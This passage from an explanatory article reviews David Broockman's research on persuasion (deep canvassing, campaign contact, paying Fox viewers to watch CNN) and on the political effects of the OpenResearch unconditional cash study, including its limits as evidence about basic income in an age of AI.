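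The video study directly tested an assumption of Broockman's earlier work and is good evidence against it. Canvassers may still need to listen, though, because people in the study had agreed to a conversation, while a voter on a doorstep can end one at any moment. Listening may help keep the voter there long enough to hear a story. *Deep Listening Training to Bridge Divides*, an experiment by other researchers with 320 delegates from 86 countries, also links good listening to attitude change, through greater intimacy and self-insight.

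The finding fits with another attempt to identify what makes these conversations persuasive. In *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?*, Kalla and Broockman (2023) distinguished three uses of stories that earlier experiments had combined. Their evidence favored "perspective-getting", which means hearing about the experience of someone from the other group. So the voter's own story about being judged or helped, which had seemed central in Miami, may matter less than the story the voter hears.

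### Why do campaigns persuade almost nobody?

Political campaigns also canvass door to door, but with much weaker results. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 earlier field experiments on mail, calls, canvassing and advertising with nine new ones of their own. They ran the new experiments with Working America, a canvassing organization they advised without pay.

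Broockman and Kalla's best estimate from the earlier experiments is that contact in the last two months before a general election wins over about one voter in 800, and the most optimistic estimate they think the evidence allows is one in 175. When they included their own studies, the average effect of personal contact alone was 0.58 percentage points (95% confidence interval −0.50 to 1.66). They had less evidence on television and online ads, and an effect of zero was only their best guess for those.

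Self-reporting can't explain this result, because some of the experiments randomised whole precincts and used the official vote counts, and their average effect was −0.02 points. Incompetent canvassing can't explain it either, since Working America's canvassers raised support for their candidate by about 11 points in Philadelphia's 2015 Democratic mayoral primary.

Timing made a large difference. In August 2016, Working America's visits raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly six points. By election day the effect had disappeared, and when the canvassers repeated the programme in the autumn, it had no detectable effect even at first. An earlier experiment with Rick Perry's television ads had also found an effect that faded within a week. A campaign that finds its message works in summer may therefore waste money on it in October.

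Kalla and Broockman attribute the pattern to party labels. By late October most voters have heard what they care to hear about the candidates, and they already know from the party label which one they prefer. Few still hold views that would push them toward the other side. Primaries and ballot measures have no party labels to guide voters, and contact seems to work better there. The average effect was 3.2 points for ballot measures and 4.5 points for primaries. Kalla and Broockman call both clearly significant, but the interval for primaries includes zero, running from −1.4 to 10.4. The Philadelphia result gives some further support.

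They also found a possible exception when Working America used early experiments to find voters who seemed persuadable and then concentrated on them. According to the Scholars Strategy Network (2017), this targeting gained an extra 5.6 votes per 100 conversations in the presidential race in one state. That figure is tentative because it comes from comparing changes in opinion over time, not from a randomised experiment. The four estimates of this kind, for two races in each of two states, average 0.018 standard deviations with a standard error of 0.021, which is compatible with no effect. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge that the apparent successes may be flukes.

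Campaigns may still matter despite these findings. The experiments compare voters who got a particular contact with voters who didn't, so they can't measure what happens when a candidate changes position or gets better press coverage. Contact can also raise turnout, as Working America's visits in North Carolina did by nearly two percentage points.

### How both results can hold

The two sets of experiments measured different things. Deep canvassers tried to change how people felt about a group and about policies affecting it, and many voters in Miami may have barely thought about transgender people before. Campaign canvassers tried to change a choice between a Democrat and a Republican, which most people had in effect made years earlier. Someone can become warmer toward immigrants and still vote for the same party, since they have many other reasons to support it.

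The conversations also differed. Working America's canvassers asked which issue mattered most to the voter and then explained the candidates' records on it. This is closer to the arguments-only version of the immigration conversation, which also failed. These experiments don't test whether campaigns would do better by switching to stories. A story might well change a voter's feelings about a candidate in June, but the party label could still outweigh it in November.

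### Paying Fox viewers to watch CNN

Some people watch partisan television for hours every day, much longer than a conversation or campaign ad lasts. To test the effect of longer exposure, Broockman and Kalla recruited 763 regular Fox News viewers who were willing to change what they watched. According to the magazine CJR (2022), the viewers reported watching an average of 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% called themselves Republicans.

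Broockman and Kalla randomly chose 304 of them, paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN during September 2020, and quizzed them regularly to check that they did. The other 459 carried on as before. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*, the paid group watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week. They learned from CNN and their attitudes became more moderate, according to the summary *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*. The Journal of Politics published the study in 2025.

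This counts against the common belief that committed partisans dismiss whatever the other side's media tell them. Broockman and Kalla attribute the change partly to "partisan coverage filtering", which Picot, in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, describes as networks choosing what to report based on whether it helps their side. A Fox viewer may hold different opinions partly because Fox never mentioned certain facts. Broockman and Kalla had a limited budget, so they tested only one direction. They paid Fox viewers to watch CNN because they expected Fox to leave out bad news about a Republican president, and would have paid CNN viewers to watch Fox if a Democrat had been in office. They didn't tell the paid group to stop watching Fox, as Truth or Fiction notes, so the experiment measured the effect of being paid to watch CNN, whatever else people watched.

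Paying people to watch CNN is even less practical than deep canvassing as a way to change minds. The payments were about $87 per viewer per week, and few of these viewers would have watched CNN at all without them. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media have real power "in part because its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

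## What did Broockman do in the OpenResearch cash study, and what did it find about politics?

Broockman was one of the principal investigators on OpenResearch's Unconditional Cash Study, which gave 1,000 low-income Americans $1,000 a month for three years. He is the first author of the study's paper on whether the money changed people's politics. It mostly didn't. Recipients were no more likely to vote, and their views on taxes and welfare hardly changed.

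### From Altman's proposal to the payments

In 2016 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had co-founded OpenAI, proposed an experiment on basic income at YC Research, a non-profit lab he had set up the year before. He expected automation to displace workers and wanted evidence on what regular payments would do for people. YC Research hired Elizabeth Rhodes, who has a doctorate in social work, to run the project. She and Broockman later discussed the study on Chris Hayes's podcast Why Is This Happening, where she recalled that no other American study of the kind was under way in 2016. Cities and charities later started their own programmes. According to The 19th (2024), more than 150 guaranteed-income programmes had run between 2018 and the release of the study's first results.

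YC Research became OpenResearch in 2020 and is now independent of Y Combinator, though Altman sits on its board. The team wrote its formal proposal in January 2020, according to OpenResearch's *Unconditional Cash Study*. Enrolment took about a year, partly because the pandemic interrupted it, and the payments ran from 2020 to 2023. Two other non-profits, one in Texas and one in Illinois, handed out the money.

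OpenResearch credits Rhodes with leading the study. It lists Broockman as a principal investigator alongside three economists, Eva Vivalt, Sarah Miller and Alexander Bartik, and names two more researchers as principal investigators for the interviews. Hayes therefore overstated Broockman's role when he introduced him as "the principal investigator". Broockman co-wrote the study's papers on employment, health, household finances and parenting, but is first author only of the political one. He called himself the "token political scientist" in a group of economists. Neither he nor Rhodes appears to have publicly explained how he came to join.

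### Keeping the control group

Participants were between 21 and 40 years old, with household incomes at most three times the federal poverty level. They came from a mix of urban, suburban and rural counties, ten around Dallas and nine around Chicago. Their household income averaged about $29,900 in 2019, so the larger payment raised it by 40%.

The organisers advertised a programme paying "$50 or more per month". After everyone had enrolled, they randomly chose 1,000 people to get $1,000 a month and 2,000 to get $50. Because nobody had signed up expecting the larger sum, the control group had no reason to feel cheated. Rhodes and her colleagues then telephoned all 1,000 winners to explain the terms, including the date the payments would end.

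Broockman said the $50 was meant to keep the control group answering surveys. People who get nothing from a study tend to stop responding, and those who leave are not a random selection. If the control participants with the most chaotic lives drop out, for instance, the ones who remain look better off than the full group is, and the researchers will underestimate the effect of the cash. According to *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, the study's pre-analysis plan for political and social attitudes, the American negative income tax experiments between 1968 and 1980 had this problem, among others.

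The $50 payments cost $3.6 million over three years, a tenth of what the treatment group received, and they seem to have been worth it. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that 97% of participants answered the survey midway through and 96% answered the final one. In Broockman's canvassing experiments, about a quarter of people typically dropped out between one survey and the next.

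Protecting recipients' existing welfare benefits was harder. An extra $12,000 a year could have disqualified people from food assistance or Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, which might have left some of them poorer. Rhodes said that she and her partners worked for years to get a law passed in Illinois, and then had to work out with officials how to apply it. The law, SB 1735, protected food assistance, cash welfare, child-care assistance, Medicaid and help with energy bills. In Texas the organisers could protect only Medicaid and energy assistance. Some Texans may therefore have gained less than $1,000 a month, although Texas benefits are smaller and harder to get.

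The researchers left out people whose benefits they could not protect, including those on federal disability payments or in subsidised housing, so the results don't cover some of the poorest people a guaranteed income would reach.

### Why measure politics at all?

Broockman said that the economists were covering the economic questions, and that he thought about what a policymaker would want to know. He also saw a chance to separate the effects of income from those of government involvement, because when someone's income changes, government is usually involved, or people think it is. For example, Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from oil money, and workers who lose their jobs may blame the president. In this trial the money came from a charity, and the researchers checked that recipients knew it.

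Broockman had no firm prediction, though he half-jokingly put himself on the team that thinks "nothing matters or almost nothing matters" in politics. He said he hadn't started out with that view. His own experiments, in which most campaign contact had little effect, probably help explain the change.

Besides conducting surveys, the researchers obtained official records of voter registration and turnout, which do not depend on what participants report. They also interviewed 156 participants roughly every six months.

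### Turnout and policy views

Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones. Political scientists have often explained this with resource theories, which hold that taking part in politics requires money, free time and knowledge. The trial gave people more money, and they used some of it to work less, so they had more free time too. If resource theories were right, turnout should have risen.

In *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) found that the cash had no effect on voting or other forms of political engagement. Recipients knew no more about politics than the control group and followed the news no more closely.

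The null result is informative because Broockman and his co-authors compared it with the increase in turnout they would expect if income itself caused the whole relationship between income and voting in the population. Suppose, as a made-up example, that people with $12,000 more a year are usually five percentage points more likely to vote. If the highest effect compatible with the experiment is three points, then extra income can't account for all five. In this way, the researchers could rule out that income explains the full relationship, though it may still have a smaller effect on voting.

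Something else must therefore explain part of the gap in turnout between rich and poor people. Broockman suggested upbringing and education, which can make people more likely both to vote and to earn well. The results fit that explanation, but a trial on adults can't test it, because three years of extra income at age 30 may not create a voting habit that a prosperous childhood would have.

Opinions were about as stable on the economic policy questions, which asked whether government should guarantee jobs, reduce income differences, spend more on the poor and unemployed, or raise taxes. Richer people are usually more conservative on economic questions, and here too Broockman and colleagues could rule out an effect of the cash as large as that relationship implies. Trust in government, polarization and support for democracy did not change.

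Receiving cash also did not make people more supportive of government cash programmes. This is the most surprising of the null results, since both self-interest and experience would be expected to increase support. The interviews help to explain it. Everyone said the money had been good for them, but many doubted that it should be a policy for everyone. Some thought other people would waste the money, and often had a particular acquaintance in mind. Others doubted that the government could run such a programme as smoothly. The study paid people on the third Wednesday of every month without making them keep proving that they qualified, unlike the welfare system they knew.

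Rhodes also ranked the policies that participants said would help them most. Cash came fairly high, but below measures to make healthcare, education and housing affordable. She concluded that people wanted their own work to cover their living costs.

### A little more warmth

The money made recipients feel slightly warmer toward others. They rated both their own racial group and other racial groups about 2 points higher on a 100-point feeling thermometer, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*. They also felt more favorable toward their state's governor. Broockman added "maybe both political parties" to this list in his December 2024 thread on the paper.

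These are small changes for $36,000 a person. The doorstep conversations in Miami had moved people about five times as far, although the canvassers there were trying to change the attitude being measured and nobody in the cash study was trying to change anyone's. Someone can feel 2 points warmer toward a governor on the thermometer and still vote against him, so these changes aren't equivalent to the one to three percentage points of the vote that can decide an election, which came up on the podcast.

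Broockman and his co-authors explain the pattern as "mood misattribution", the idea that people in a good mood judge everything more kindly, including things unrelated to their mood. The main evidence is that ratings rose for so many unrelated groups, which a chance result on one question out of dozens would not explain.

Two other findings fit the mood explanation less well. The effect on feelings about governors was larger in Illinois than in Texas, and larger under Democratic governors than Republican ones, whereas a good mood ought to help any incumbent. Recipients' well-being also improved only in the first year and then fell back to the control group's level, according to the employment paper. If the warmer feelings outlasted the better mood, mood can't be the whole explanation. Recipients may have answered more generously because they were grateful to the people asking.

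### Work as a duty

Recipients also seemed to value work more. They were less likely than the control group to agree that people should not have to work if they don't want to, and more likely to see work as a duty to society. They may also have become a little more supportive of work requirements for Medicaid. On average, though, they were working slightly less themselves.

Broockman warned against overstating the finding, and his paper reports only "some evidence" for it. He offered two explanations. Recipients may have wanted to show the researchers that they wouldn't misuse the money, without having changed their minds. Or they may have credited themselves for what the money made possible. For example, someone who used it to search for a job and then found one could conclude that hard work is rewarded. He thought the pattern was strongest among people who got jobs during the study.

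The first explanation is a problem for the surveys more generally, because recipients knew they were in a study of cash payments, whereas the surveys in Broockman's canvassing experiments had hidden their purpose. The turnout result is safer because it comes from voting records, not from answers that recipients could adjust to please the researchers.

### Does it matter who sends the money?

Earlier research had given Broockman reason to expect an effect on turnout. Studies suggest that winning Oregon's lottery for Medicaid access made people more likely to vote, and Alaska's oil dividend seems to have a similar effect. The OpenResearch payments were larger than Alaska's dividend, which was $1,606 for all of 2019, but they did not raise turnout.

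Broockman's explanation is that people respond politically to a benefit when they can trace it to government, a property political scientists call traceability. Someone who gets health insurance from the state has a stake in what the state does next and a reason to vote, while a cheque from a charity gives the recipient more money but no new stake.

To support the argument, he cited a study of the New Deal by the political scientist Brian Hamel. In the 1930s the Works Progress Administration hired and paid the unemployed directly, and this increased support for the Democratic Party, which had created it. The Public Works Administration had no such effect. It subsidised jobs at private firms, where workers were less likely to notice the government's role.

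The argument is plausible, but the cash trial does not test it directly, because every recipient got the money from a non-profit and no comparison group got the same sum from government. The contrast comes from separate studies, which also differ in place, period, population and kind of benefit. Health insurance, for example, might raise turnout in ways that cash does not. A direct test would give everyone the same payment and randomly vary who visibly sends it. The trial does show that the money alone was not enough to raise turnout, which makes it harder to attribute the turnout effects of public programmes to higher income.

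Broockman's results suggest that improving people's lives does little by itself to win their votes, and that voters have to know whom to thank, though even then they may not be grateful. This casts doubt on what some Democrats called deliverism during Joe Biden's presidency, the hope that voters would reward the party for improving their lives. Recipients tended to credit themselves when things went well. Broockman saw a parallel in how Americans had responded to inflation, when they took credit for their higher wages but blamed government for higher prices.

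Hayes wondered whether $5,000 a month would have transformed people when $1,000 did not. Broockman guessed that it would not, because people get used to what they have and politics shifts from material questions toward social ones as societies grow richer. He conceded that the trial contained only a hint of this, and nobody has run a version with the larger payments. Rhodes said the averages don't show that the money made a great difference for some people and was not enough for others.

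### Employment and health

In the January 2026 revision of the employment paper, Vivalt and colleagues estimate that the transfer lowered participants' annual income, excluding the payments, by about $1,800, their labor market participation by 4.1 percentage points, and their work by one to two hours a week. The health paper's current abstract, in Sarah Miller's *New Research*, reports large but temporary improvements in stress and food security. Physical health did not improve, and neither did mental health after the first year.

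### What can the trial show about basic income and AI?

Altman originally asked about a future in which machines do much of the work. The trial can provide only part of the answer because it did not test universal basic income.

Participants knew the payments were temporary. Someone whose $1,000 a month will end after three years has good reason to keep a job she might leave if the money were permanent, and less reason to rethink her politics.

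The payments were also not universal. A thousand recipients spread across 19 counties were too few to raise rents in Dallas or change wages in Chicago. If every adult received $1,000 a month, prices and wages might both change, and someone would have to pay the taxes to fund it. The study could not detect such effects because it compared individuals, and these effects would reach everyone.

The source of the money matters most for the political results. A national basic income would be very easy to trace to the government, which would send the cheque, and politicians would fight over its size at every election. By Broockman's own argument, the finding that cash did not affect turnout may not apply to such a programme. The finding that people's economic views are stable is somewhat more likely to apply, but recipients of a real programme would also be defending a benefit they could lose.

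The trial did not test a basic income in a world where automation had left people unable to find work. Wages for low-paid workers were rising quickly at the time, most people who wanted a job could look for one, and the $1,000 came on top of earnings. The essay *On the UBI Paper*, published on LessWrong, argues that a fall in work counts against a basic income today, when we want recipients to become more productive, but would not in a world where they "cannot gainfully work". It concludes that a study like this one "tells us little about that world", which seems right for the employment results. The essay adds that inflation and rent-seeking would still be the best objections to a basic income in such a world, and the trial could not measure those either.

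People nevertheless cite the study in debates about AI. In November 2026, *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too* (Mureithi 2026) described an Al Jazeera explainer on basic income and automation that drew on OpenResearch's findings. The trial is useful evidence on how low-income Americans use extra cash, but it provides no evidence on how many jobs AI will eliminate or how people would live without them.

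According to Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, Altman told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed payments alone would not be enough to handle the economic changes AI brings. He now prefers to give citizens a share in AI, through public wealth funds or an allotment of computing power. Broockman does not appear to have made any public statement on AI.
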